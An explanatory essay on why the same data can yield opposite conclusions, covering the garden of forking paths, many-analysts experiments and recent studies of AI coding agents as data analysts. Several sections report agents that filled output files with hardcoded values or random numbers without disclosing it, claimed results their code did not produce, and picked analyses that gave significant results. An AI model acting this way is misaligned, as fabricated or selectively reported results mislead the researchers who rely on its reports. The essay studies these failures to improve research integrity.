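# Same Data, Different Conclusions: Why Primary Data Alone Does Not Keep AI Analysis Honest

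## How the same data can support opposite conclusions

Data analysis uses records and measurements to answer questions such as whether a policy worked or which habits go with which diseases. Researchers now hand much of this work to AI analysts, which are language-model agents that write and run their own analysis code and report a conclusion. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

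One way to keep an AI analyst honest is to make it work from primary data (the original records or measurements, not someone's summary of them) and to save its code so that anyone can rerun it and check the numbers. This is worth doing, but two analysts can still start from the same records, write bug-free code, and report opposite conclusions.

### Two slopes from four observations

A dataset is a table in which each row is an observation, such as one country in one year, and each column is a variable, such as the share of immigrants in the population. A question like "does immigration reduce support for the welfare state?" is too vague to answer directly from such a table. The analyst first has to choose an estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. The analyst then makes analytic choices, decisions that the data do not settle, such as which countries to drop, how to measure support, and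 which variables to adjust for. One complete set of these choices is a specification, and it yields one number, the estimate.

The most common tool is regression. In its simplest form, it fits a straight line to the observations by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The slope is the average difference in the outcome associated with one more unit of the predictor. Analysts often add other variables, called controls, to compare like with like. Controlling for age, for example, in effect compares people of the same age.

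Here is a made-up dataset, small enough to work by hand. It covers two countries in the same two survey years.

| Country | Survey | Immigrant share (%) | Support for welfare (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 5 | 70 |
| A | second | 10 | 72 |
| B | first | 15 | 50 |
| B | second | 20 | 52 |

Suppose one analyst pools all four rows. The average immigrant share is 12.5 and the average support is 61. For each row, the analyst multiplies the distance from the average share by the distance from the average support, and the four products add up to −190. The squared distances from the average share add up to 125. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of −190/125 = −1.52, so each extra percentage point of immigrants goes with about 1.5 points less support.

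Another analyst compares each country only with itself. In country A, the share rose by 5 points and support rose by 2, a slope of 2/5 = +0.4. The slope in country B is also +0.4, as is the slope from a regression with country as a control variable.

Both slopes are correct. They differ because the pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope between the countries and the slope within them. The slope between the countries' averages, (7.5, 71) for A and (17.5, 51) for B, is −2, while the slope within each country is +0.4. Of the 125 units of variation in immigrant share, 100 lie between the countries and 25 within them, so the pooled slope is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0.4 = −1.52. It mostly reflects B's higher immigrant share and lower support for welfare.

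So the two analysts have answered different questions. The pooled slope measures whether places with more immigrants show less support, while the within-country slope measures whether support falls in a country as its own immigrant share rises. For a claim about what immigration *does*, the within-country slope has the advantage of not comparing A with B, which surely differ in wealth, history and much else. But a recession between the two surveys could have raised support for welfare in both countries whatever happened to immigration. A third analyst who also controlled for survey year to address this would get no estimate, because that requires the immigrant share to change by different amounts in the two countries, and it rose by exactly five points in both.

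Analysts report two measures of uncertainty with an estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, if the model's assumptions hold. For the pooled slope, the interval runs from about −4.4 to +1.4, which is very wide, as expected with only four points. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true value were zero. Here it is about 0.15. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

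Both measures are calculated as if the specification were correct. If the four-point pattern were repeated a hundred times, as if 400 separate observations had come in, the confidence interval for the pooled slope would shrink to roughly −1.6 to −1.4. The extra data would make the pooled analyst more certain but leave the two analysts' estimates equally far apart, with the within-country slope still at +0.4, now far outside the interval.

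In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned AI analysts opposing beliefs about immigration and had them use real survey data to study its effect on welfare support across countries. Two of the agents ran essentially the same pooled regression and saw the same small, mostly negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took them as evidence that immigration lowers support. The other wrote that the pooled approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and turned to variation within countries. A statistician could defend either choice. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) recall that 73 teams of human experts with identical immigration data also reached different estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

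A conclusion is *grounded* if one can trace it to real data through code that runs and gives the reported numbers. It is *faithful* if it fairly represents what the data support across the defensible ways of analysing them. The claim "Support falls by 1.52 points for each point of immigration" is grounded in the table above, but it is hardly faithful if it leaves out that the sign flips within each country.

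### Invention, selection and overstatement

An AI analyst can mislead its reader by inventing a result, by selecting a real result from many, or by drawing a stronger conclusion than its estimates support. Each of these problems needs a different check.

The crudest way to reach a false conclusion is to invent the results. In several failed attempts to reproduce published physics papers in the *PRBench* (2026) tests, the agent wrote plausible simulation code, the code crashed or ran too slowly, and the agent then filled the required output files using simplified formulas or hardcoded values. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports similar behavior in the earth sciences, where agents responded to a failed download by saving random numbers under names that looked like real model output. The written report may not disclose any of this. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues,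 2026) notes that an agent may claim a result its own code does not produce. The paper also compares two AI judges on research runs that human experts had already marked for failures of every kind. The judge with only the transcript found 63.5% of the marked failures, compared with 80.7% for the judge with the code, logs and data files.

Tracing and rerunning help here because random numbers do not lead back to a real measurement, and anyone who opens the code can see them. The developers in *From FAIR to AWARE* now have a program that scans for the pattern and stops the run.

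A number in a paper can match the recorded data and still come from the wrong result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist somewhere in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run than the paper said. A check that only looked for the number in the files passed 87–95% of these. The team's stricter checker, which also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right result, certified 85 claims, and human annotators could trace 78 of them. The researchers note that certification means only that the recorded files support the number, so the experiment behind it may still be unsound.

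This kind of check does not catch selection at all. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data on vitamin D and depression from the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. They asked one agent for an analysis showing that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other for one showing no link. Both had to make defensible analytic choices. They told the first agent to use the survey's sampling weights and control for many variables, including income, education and smoking. They told the second to run an unweighted analysis on a narrower sample and control for little beyond age and sex.

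The first agent reported that each extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023, p = 0.0006). The second agent's estimate was essentially zero (p = 0.855). Anyone who reran either agent's code on the survey files should get the same number. This is a toy experiment, and the instructions determined many of the agents' choices, so it is poor evidence of how agents behave on their own. Many epidemiologists would also object to dropping the survey weights. But it does show that the same records can produce both results, and that a reader who sees only one report has no way to know about the other.

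The pair also illustrates overstatement. The second agent gave its interval per nanomole. Multiplied by ten to match the first agent's units, the interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The two sets of numbers therefore hardly conflict. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first one found, so a fair summary would have been "we found no clear evidence of a link" rather than "there is no link." The conflict is largely between the verdicts, the final statements that a hypothesis is or is not supported. Unless the analyst has stated beforehand which results would count as support (a decision rule), the same estimates can lead to either verdict. In an extreme case, Alizadeh and colleagues told one agent to look for supporting results, and its "supported" verdicts rose from 10% to 90% of runs while its estimates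 barely changed.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) give a rough measure of how often errors get through at this last step. Their system, Kosmos, writes research reports in which every statement cites either the code behind it or a published paper. They took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one without seeing the cited code or paper. Of the statements based on data analysis, 85.5% held up, compared with 57.9% of those that combined results into an interpretation. The sample is small (the percentages fit 47 of 55 and 11 of 19), so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the interpretations failed most often even though they also cited sources, and they are usually what a reader takes away.

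### The garden of forking paths

An honest analyst, or a well-behaved AI, can refrain from trying twenty analyses and hiding nineteen, which statisticians call fishing or p-hacking. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in *The garden of forking paths* (2013) that refraining is not enough to prevent selection. They distinguish four ways of arriving at a test, described here using *y* for the data, *T* for the test, and φ for the analytic choices (exclusions, controls, and which subgroup to look at).

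- There is only one possible test, T(y).
- Many tests are possible, but the analyst fixed the choices before seeing the data: T(y; φ).
- The analyst runs a single test, whose choices depend on what the data look like: T(y; φ(y)).
- The analyst runs many tests and reports the best: T(y; φ_best(y)).

Researchers accused of fishing for results reply truthfully that they ran only one analysis, and they take this to mean that they fixed their choices in advance. Gelman and Loken think most of them ran one test whose form depended on the data.

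This matters even if the researcher runs only one test, because a p-value depends on data that did not occur. It is the probability of a result at least this extreme across all the datasets chance might have produced, so calculating it requires knowing what the analyst would have done with each of them. Their invented study tests whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a maths problem when it concerns health care or the military. If the expected pattern appears among men but not women, the researcher can explain it by saying that men are more ideological, and test only the men. If it had appeared only among women, the researcher could have said that women are more sensitive to context, and tested only the women. The researcher ran one test, but chance had at least two ways to produce a "finding", and the p-value calculation accounted for only one.

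One published paper claimed that men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, affects their views on redistributing wealth, and that the effect varies with their social status. In the American sample, the effect was not significant on the original attitude scale. The researchers noticed that two of the questions correlated poorly with the rest and dropped them, and the effect became significant. Dropping unreliable questions is ordinary good practice, but the meaning of the reported p-value depends on whether the researchers would have looked for unreliable questions if the full scale had given a significant result, and nobody can know that.

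Gelman and Loken admit that it may seem unfair to criticise people for analyses they might have run if the data had been different. They reply that anyone who uses p-values has already accepted that kind of reasoning. They also say that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large and measurements are precise, but cause problems when effects are small and the data are noisy. When the American Statistical Association asked researchers to disclose how many analyses they had run, Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agreed with the request but called it insufficient, because the count leaves out everything the researchers would have done with different data.

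Researchers can test an AI analyst in a way they can't test a human one, by erasing its memory and giving it a slightly different dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues reset their agents and reran them on random subsamples of the same data, to see whether an agent was more likely to pick its original analysis when that analysis gave a favorable result. On data about immigration and welfare support, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but still chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Another agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used the same specification throughout on data from a well-known minimum-wage study. So the dependence of analysis on data that Gelman and Loken could only infer is real and measurable in some agents on some tasks, and an agent's own account of its restraint is a poor guide to how restrained it is. Gunsilius and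 colleagues also asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no true effects. The agents got significant results 54% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a valid test chosen in advance. Because that request comes close to asking agents to search for significance, the figures are best read as a measure of how much room the choice of analysis leaves for finding it.

### Formulaic papers from a genuine survey

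NHANES, the source of the vitamin D data, shows how much room for choice analysts can have across a whole literature. The survey interviews, examines and takes blood from around 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle, and its latest release has over 700 variables. The data are free, and software packages can fetch them with a few lines of code.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single predictor to a single health condition. An average of 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

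The survey data are genuine, and Suchak and colleagues grant that the statistics in such papers may be sound in each paper taken alone, but problems appear when the papers are considered together. Twenty-eight of them each reported a significant link between depression and a factor such as blood cadmium, poor dental health or vitamin C. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one family of tests and applied a standard correction for the false positives that accumulate over many tests. Thirteen links remained significant. The 15 that did not included vitamin D, which had an original p-value of 0.032. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is debatable, because nobody knows how many links researchers tested in all. If many null results went unpublished, counting only 28 tests made the correction too lenient.

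They then took 14 papers on one blood marker of inflammation and compared the survey years each paper used with the years available. By their count, 10 of the 14 used only part of the data. Two papers linked the marker to diabetes, one with data from 2003–2018 and the other with data from 2017–2020, though the survey had diabetes data for all of 1999–2020. Some of the gaps look innocent; the papers on kidney stones and overactive bladder missed only the latest release. The comparison shows that researchers could choose which years to use and often left some out without giving a reason, but it does not prove that anyone tried other years first. Many papers also discussed particular age groups or one sex, which gives researchers a similar choice over which data to use.

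In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) cite a more thorough NHANES analysis in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and food security. They also found three papers that reported the link from simpler analyses. Those three had 30 citations in total, while the more thorough paper had 2.

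Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI caused much of the surge in papers, and refer in their abstract to an "explosion of AI-assisted productivity". For each paper they recorded the predictor, condition, population, survey years, journal and corresponding author's affiliation, but not whether its authors had used AI. They base their suspicion on the timing, the papers' formulaic look, and how easily software can now pull the data. Some of their own figures fit other explanations at least as well. The count had already jumped to 33 in 2022, although ChatGPT was not released until the end of that November. Before 2021, 2 of 25 papers had a primary affiliation in China, compared with 292 of 316 from 2021 on, so a change in who was publishing, and in what their employers rewarded, could account for a large part of the rise.

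Later work has made the suspicion more plausible without settling it. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's pairing of predictor and outcome, 12 of them from 2022 and 198 from 2024. They also had language models rewrite three published papers, at about two hours' work each, and the results stayed below the usual warning thresholds of a leading plagiarism checker. This shows that papers could be mass-produced this way, but Maupin and colleagues say their findings do not reveal the mechanism behind the 411. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) widened the search to other open health datasets and attributed the growth only "in part" to AI-assisted and formulaic workflows. They forecast publication counts for 36 datasets from the trend before 2023 and measured how far the real counts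 departed from the forecast, a method summarised in the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026). This comparison can show when a surge began and how large it was, but not whether an author used a language model or reused an old script.

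## Experiments with many human teams and one dataset

Gelman and Loken's argument depends on what one researcher would have done if the data had been different. It is much easier to observe what other researchers do with the same data. In a many-analysts experiment, the organisers give independent analysts the same dataset and hypothesis, then compare their answers. Any differences must come from the analysts' choices or mistakes.

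### Red cards and skin tone

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The dataset paired 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain with every referee they had met in their careers, for a total of 146,028 pairs. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

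The organisers converted all the teams' answers to odds ratios, where 1 means that the lightest- and darkest-skinned players had the same odds of a red card. The median estimate was 1.31, or 31% higher odds for the darkest-skinned players, and the estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant negative effect.

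The range makes the teams look further apart than they were, because the estimates at both ends are very imprecise. The lowest estimate, 0.89, has a confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.60. The highest, 2.93, has an interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which is wide enough to include almost any plausible effect. Of the 29 estimates, 24 lie between 1.02 and 1.48.

Whether a team was among the twenty that found a significant effect or the nine that did not depended little on the size of its estimate. Two teams estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but one had an interval of 1.04 to 1.57 and the other 0.77 to 2.13, so only the first result counts as significant. The team with the largest estimate is among the nine, and a team that found an odds ratio of just 1.03 is among the twenty because its interval was extremely narrow.

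The teams used 21 different sets of control variables and disagreed about how to handle repeated appearances of the same players and referees in the data. Silberzahn and colleagues checked whether differences between the analysts could explain the results. Teams with more statistical expertise found a significant effect somewhat more often than the others (78% against 68%), but their estimates were about as spread out. Ratings by fellow analysts had almost no relation to the size of the estimates. The team leaders' initial beliefs had a correlation of only 0.14 with their final results, but with 29 teams the interval for that correlation reaches 0.49, so the experiment was too small to rule out a fairly strong effect of prior belief.

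### Brain scans, financial markets and immigration

Researchers in other fields soon ran similar experiments. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions under risk. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, the teams had to answer nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity related to some feature of the decision. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that no two teams prepared the images in the same way and that their conclusions varied considerably.

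Yes-or-no answers are hard to interpret, as the two estimates of 1.28 illustrate. Teams that disagree may have found very different levels of activity, or nearly the same level on either side of a threshold. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister et al., 2024) excludes the experiment from its comparison of many-analysts studies because the experiment's main outcome had no effect size. But the teams also submitted full maps of their test statistics, so a finer comparison is possible.

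In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) recruited 164 teams and called the spread in their estimates "nonstandard errors". A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, while a nonstandard error measures how much it varies between researchers using the same sample. The confidence intervals in a published paper normally cover only the variation between samples.

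Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, note that both groups found large differences between teams and had little success in explaining them. Breznau and colleagues thought they could explain the differences better by recording every step of every team's work. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data came from an international survey of up to 31 countries in up to five years between 1985 and 2016, with six questions about what government should provide. Each team first reproduced part of a published study on the topic, then submitted a plan, then ran its own models. Every researcher on a team that finished became a co-author whatever the team found, so nobody needed a striking result.

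The teams produced 1,253 estimates. With each team weighted equally, about 58% of the results did not differ significantly from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams gave separate conclusions for the number of immigrants in a country and for the change in that number. Of the 89 conclusions in all, teams rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

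Breznau and colleagues coded 166 decisions in the teams' models and tested how well the 107 made by at least three teams predicted the results. The design of the analysis explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that a "hidden universe" of tiny, often unnoticed decisions drives results.

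That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports. An estimate follows from the data and the code, so a complete description of both would explain all the variance. The 95.2% is only the share that a particular statistical model left unexplained. Breznau and colleagues also generated 2,304 models by computer, so that every choice was known, and tried to predict those estimates from 23 decisions. They explained just over 16% of the variance. Presumably many choices matter only in combination with others, and a model with about twenty variables can't represent all the combinations. Some of the hidden universe probably consists of choices that the researchers had recorded.

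### A hundred published studies

The organisers of all these experiments chose their own questions, and may have chosen ones on which analysts were unusually likely to disagree. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, largely avoided this problem by drawing 100 studies from a stratified random sample of articles. The articles were published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to marketing. The team took one claim from each study, such as that earlier violent conflict makes a proliferation threat more salient. At least five analysts independently tested each claim on the original data. In all, 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses.

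Each analyst had two tasks. In the first, they could run as many analyses as they liked but had to reach a single conclusion about the claim. In the second, they had to produce one statistical result to compare with one in the original paper. If the paper had several results that could be compared, the organisers gave instructions that singled one out, such as whether to exclude certain cases, but let analysts choose the statistical method.

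The organisers converted the second set of results to Cohen's *d* where they could, so that they could compare them. In the simplest case, *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. The organisers had decided in advance to call two results the same if they were within 0.05 of each other, and they also reported the comparison using a threshold of 0.2.

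| What counts as agreement with the original | Reanalyses that agreed | Studies in which every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 34% of 396 | 5% of 95 |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 57% of 396 | 23% of 95 |
| Same conclusion | 74% of 504 | 34% of 100 |

The table gives 34% for two different measures, the share of individual reanalyses that closely matched the original effect size and the share of claims on which every analyst agreed with the original conclusion. Of the reanalyses that reached a different conclusion, nearly all found no effect or an inconclusive result. Only 2% of the 504 reanalyses found an effect in the opposite direction.

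The bottom row also hints at where the disagreement lies. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, whatever the claim, all five analysts would agree on about 22% of claims (0.736⁵). They all agreed on 34%, so the disagreement is somewhat concentrated, with some claims holding up under almost any analysis and others being much more fragile. A reader of a single paper can't tell from the 74% which kind of claim it makes.

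Three quarters of the reanalyses agreed on the conclusion but only a third agreed on the size, because agreeing on size is a far harder test. Suppose a study compares two groups of 200 people and finds a *d* of 0.43, the median among the original results. The standard error is about 0.10, so any estimate above roughly 0.20 is statistically significant. Analysts who get 0.25 and 0.60 will both say that the claim holds, even though one effect is more than twice the other. To match the original size, an estimate has to fall between 0.38 and 0.48. Conversely, estimates of 0.19 and 0.21 are practically the same, but an analyst who goes by statistical significance will draw different conclusions from them.

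The example also shows that the narrow band is rather strict. The original study's confidence interval would extend about 0.20 on either side of its estimate, so a reanalysis could easily fall outside the band and still be well within the study's reported uncertainty. The wider band is less strict, but 43% of reanalyses fell outside it too.

Converting results to Cohen's *d* probably adds some spread. The organisers worked largely from test statistics, such as *t*, the estimate divided by its standard error. A common formula is *d* = 2*t*/√df, where df is roughly the number of observations. With *t* = 3 and df = 400, *d* is 0.30. Suppose another analyst adds a control variable that is unrelated to the predictor but reduces the unexplained variation in the outcome, so that the standard error falls by a fifth. Then *t* rises to 3.75 and *d* to 0.375, and the two analysts count as disagreeing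 even though their estimates are identical in the original units. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that such conversions depend on assumptions that may not always hold.

The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects. The mean was 0.49, compared with 0.73 in the original studies, and the median was 0.35, compared with 0.43. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. Selection alone would produce some of this gap, because every claim in the sample came with a statistically significant result. Even if every original author had picked an analysis at random, including only the significant results would make the average reanalysis weaker than the original. Under any of these explanations, a reader of one published estimate can expect other defensible analyses to give a somewhat smaller number.

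For nearly half of the experimental claims, all the reanalysts confirmed the original conclusion, compared with less than a third of the observational claims. This makes sense because random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the analyst has fewer decisions to make about controls. Larger samples did not improve agreement, just as more data did not bring the two slopes in the two-country example closer. The analysts' self-rated expertise made no visible difference either, though most of them rated themselves highly.

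Some features of the design probably make published research look more robust than it is. The sample excluded studies whose data could not be obtained or whose original result could not be reproduced with the original method. The analysts could also read the original paper, which may have steered them towards its approach, although the desire to find something new may have pushed some of them away from it. In the Max Planck Society's *Analytical method has impact on the findings* (2026), Aczel comments that the results "do not call into question the credibility of earlier research" but that a single analysis often understates the uncertainty. This seems about right, since only 2% of reanalyses reached the opposite conclusion.

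### Different answers or different questions

Many of the red-card teams were answering different questions, so disagreement among reasonable analysts doesn't fully explain their different results. Two sociologists who went through the teams' reports in 2021 found at least four interpretations of the task.

The teams had different estimands. Some took the question literally and compared how often dark- and light-skinned players get red cards, which needs no control variables. Most took it as a question about discrimination, or whether referees treat two players differently when they differ only in skin tone. Answering that requires adjusting for things like position, because defenders get more red cards. Others tried to predict red cards as well as possible and then checked whether skin tone was among the useful predictors. This approach encourages analysts to include variables such as goals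 scored, which a red card can affect because a player who has been sent off can't score. Still others saw the experiment as a chance to try unusual methods.

The two sociologists then settled on the discrimination question and ran all 486 combinations of the controls and codings they considered reasonable. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, and every estimate was above 1. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams. The sociologists concluded that the red-card experiment had mostly shown what happens when researchers start from an unclear question.

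This is a good argument, but the comparison between 0.06 and 0.45 overstates it. Most of the original spread comes from two teams, whose estimates were 2.88 and 2.93. Without them the standard deviation is about 0.18. The 486 specifications all came from two people who used one type of regression and left out whatever they thought was wrong, so their results were bound to be more alike than those of 29 separate teams. A fairer test uses the ten teams that were clearly studying discrimination, whose estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10. That is still a real improvement on 0.18, although those teams may have been more careful in other ways too.

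A clearer question did much less to reduce disagreement about statistical significance. Of the 486 estimates, 68% were significant, almost the same as the 69% of original teams that found a significant effect. An analyst who picked one of these specifications at random would still have about a one in three chance of reporting no significant effect. The vagueness of the question explains much of the disagreement about the size of the effect, but clarifying it does not settle whether the effect is significant when the evidence is close to the threshold.

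Agreement between analyses also does not show that their answer is right. The data did not record how many minutes each player spent on the pitch or how often he committed fouls. The two sociologists calculated that a fairly weak unmeasured factor of this kind would make the skin-tone effect non-significant. They think it likely that such factors exist and that the 486 consistent estimates do not reflect discrimination.

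Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar complaint about the immigration experiment. The teams had two main measures of immigration and six survey questions, on subjects from pensions to housing, and could compare countries with each other or follow each country over time. These are different hypotheses, and Engzell thinks it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. The published study that the teams started from had also reported a wide range of estimates and mostly failed to support the hypothesis. On this view, the experiment largely confirmed an earlier null result.

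In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), the organisers Breznau and Rinke answer that they wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, where a researcher has a general hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. They say nobody yet knows how much of the variation a more specific hypothesis would remove. Finding out requires an experiment that tightens the instructions in stages, and researchers have since run one.

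Both sides have a point. The vagueness of a question is a very good reason to distrust a confident answer to it, but a poor reason to distrust statistics. People who ask an analyst, human or AI, whether immigration reduces support for welfare rarely specify an estimand, so the reader needs to know which one the analyst chose.

### Small effects and noise

Another objection is that Breznau's teams barely disagreed. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, point out that 90% of the standardised estimates lay between −0.037 and +0.037. In these estimates, a one-unit increase in immigration was associated with a change in support of less than 4% of a standard deviation in either direction. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even an effect this small can be statistically significant. Sorting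 the estimates into "negative", "positive" and "not significant" therefore makes results clustered around zero look as if they fall into three distinct groups.

Mathur and colleagues also used methods from meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies statistically, to remove the spread caused by ordinary statistical error. The range containing 90% of the effects then shrank to ±0.014. If the distributions before and after this correction have roughly the same shape, only about a seventh of the original variance is left. The coded decisions may therefore have predicted so little because there was very little systematic variation to predict.

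The narrower range is probably too narrow. Meta-analysis was designed for studies with separate samples, where each estimate has its own random error. These teams all used the same survey, so they had much of their error in common, and shared error doesn't make estimates differ. Subtracting it as if it were independent removes some real differences between analyses. The wider range of ±0.037 doesn't depend on this correction and is enough to support the main point.

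Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023), the organisers, largely concede in *Reply to Mathur et al*. They say they should have paid more attention to effect sizes, but warn that a small effect can still be important. They also point out that almost a third of their teams' conclusions supported the hypothesis despite the tiny effects (by their own counts it was 23 of 89, nearer a quarter). So the remaining disagreement among the teams is mainly about whether the results support the hypothesis.

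Engzell adds that much of the variation was between models from the same team rather than between teams. Breznau and Rinke put the between-team share of the variance at 11.2%. They reasonably call this nontrivial, but it leaves nearly nine tenths of the variance among models run by the same team. A team that reports all its models, rather than only one, therefore shows readers much of that variation.

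### Mistakes and prior views

Some of the spread is due to error. Breznau and colleagues could not reproduce some of the results when they checked the teams' code, because the code contained mistakes or did not match the model the team had intended. Some teams changed their results and even their conclusions after learning of these problems. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, also attribute part of the variability in this literature to avoidable pitfalls.

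One modelling choice in the red-card experiment was on the border between error and judgement. Ten teams had controlled for a player's league or club, but the data gave only his league and club in 2014, while the red cards came from his whole career, and many players had moved during their careers. One team leader noticed that these controls might explain some of the non-significant results. After a debate about whether the controls were defensible, the organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without them and let each team decide which version to keep. The published results follow this correction, so they probably understate how much the teams would have differed if nobody had discussed the analyses with other teams.

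Peer ratings of the analyses in these experiments are weaker evidence against error than they look. The organisers often argue that error can't be the main explanation, because the ratings do not predict the results. But in Aczel's experiment, the peer evaluators read a description of each analysis along with its results and did not check whether the code matched the description. A well-designed analysis with a bug could easily get a high rating.

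The researchers' prior views are a more worrying explanation. Breznau and colleagues found no significant association between the researchers' attitudes to immigration and their results, but George Borjas and Nate Breznau later re-examined the same experiment and found one. According to Alizadeh and colleagues' summary of that later work, the researchers' views were associated with both the models they chose and the conclusions they reported, and researchers opposed to immigration shifted their estimates through particular methodological choices.

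Researchers have therefore reached two different answers from the same data about whether ideology affected the results, and Breznau is an author of both. The answers may be compatible. The original analysis looked for a correlation between attitude scores and each team's average estimate, which could easily miss an effect that works through a few specific choices or appears only among researchers with strong views. But the new result is also a correlation. People's views on immigration may partly reflect what they know about the subject, and that knowledge could legitimately affect how they analyse it.

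If Borjas and Breznau are right, some of what looks like honest disagreement is predictable from the analysts' politics. Each choice may still be defensible, but we can't assume that different analysts' choices are random and will cancel out on average. If most of the people who study a topic share the same views, their estimates could agree with one another and still all be biased in the same direction.

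### What the submitted analyses leave out

The organisers of a many-analysts experiment see what the analysts submit, but not the models they tried and abandoned. Even Breznau and colleagues, who set out to observe every step, coded the teams' decisions from the submitted models. They also collected the teams' plans beforehand, and Alizadeh and colleagues compared these with the final submissions for 20 of the teams. Those teams had submitted about 1.8 times as many models as their plans implied. Submitting extra models is harmless and may even be helpful, but it shows that analysts don't reliably follow their plans.

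The results also leave out people who dropped out. In the red-card experiment, 77 researchers expressed interest, 33 teams submitted a first report and 29 submitted a final one. For the hundred published studies, 1,141 people signed up and 459 submitted work on time. Those who gave up may have found the data confusing or concluded that the question was unanswerable. One of Breznau's teams reported reaching that conclusion after preliminary tests, but others could have left without saying so.

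These experiments also can't measure how often researchers choose an analysis for its result, because the organisers removed most of the usual incentives by promising co-authorship whatever the findings or by paying a flat fee. They measured the spread of results among people with little to gain from any particular answer. That spread shows how much room there is for selective reporting, and ordinary researchers, who need publishable results, may use more of that room. Five analysts per study are also likely to miss unusual approaches, so the full range of defensible results could be a good deal wider than the observed one.

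Finally, when the data come from the real world, the organisers don't know the correct answer, so they can tell that two analysts disagree but not which is closer to the truth. Simulated data can help, because their creators know what they contain. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* (Veronese et al., 2021) describes a brain-imaging challenge in which results differed even on a simulated dataset that gave the analysts fewer choices than a real study would.

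## Experiments with many AI analysts left to their own judgement

Human analysts differ in training, beliefs and career interests, and the organisers of a many-analysts experiment can't easily separate the effects. Repeated runs of a single AI model remove those differences. Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposing beliefs, but several other groups have set a task and let the agents use their own judgement.

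### One prompt, many results

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse twelve years of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. Each had to combine the yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander varied the prompt format and the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each combination ten times, for 480 attempts in all.

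Runs with identical settings often gave different results, even at temperature zero. The estimated slopes varied in size and sign. Most, like a human analyst's estimate, were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a reader would take a few of them as significant.

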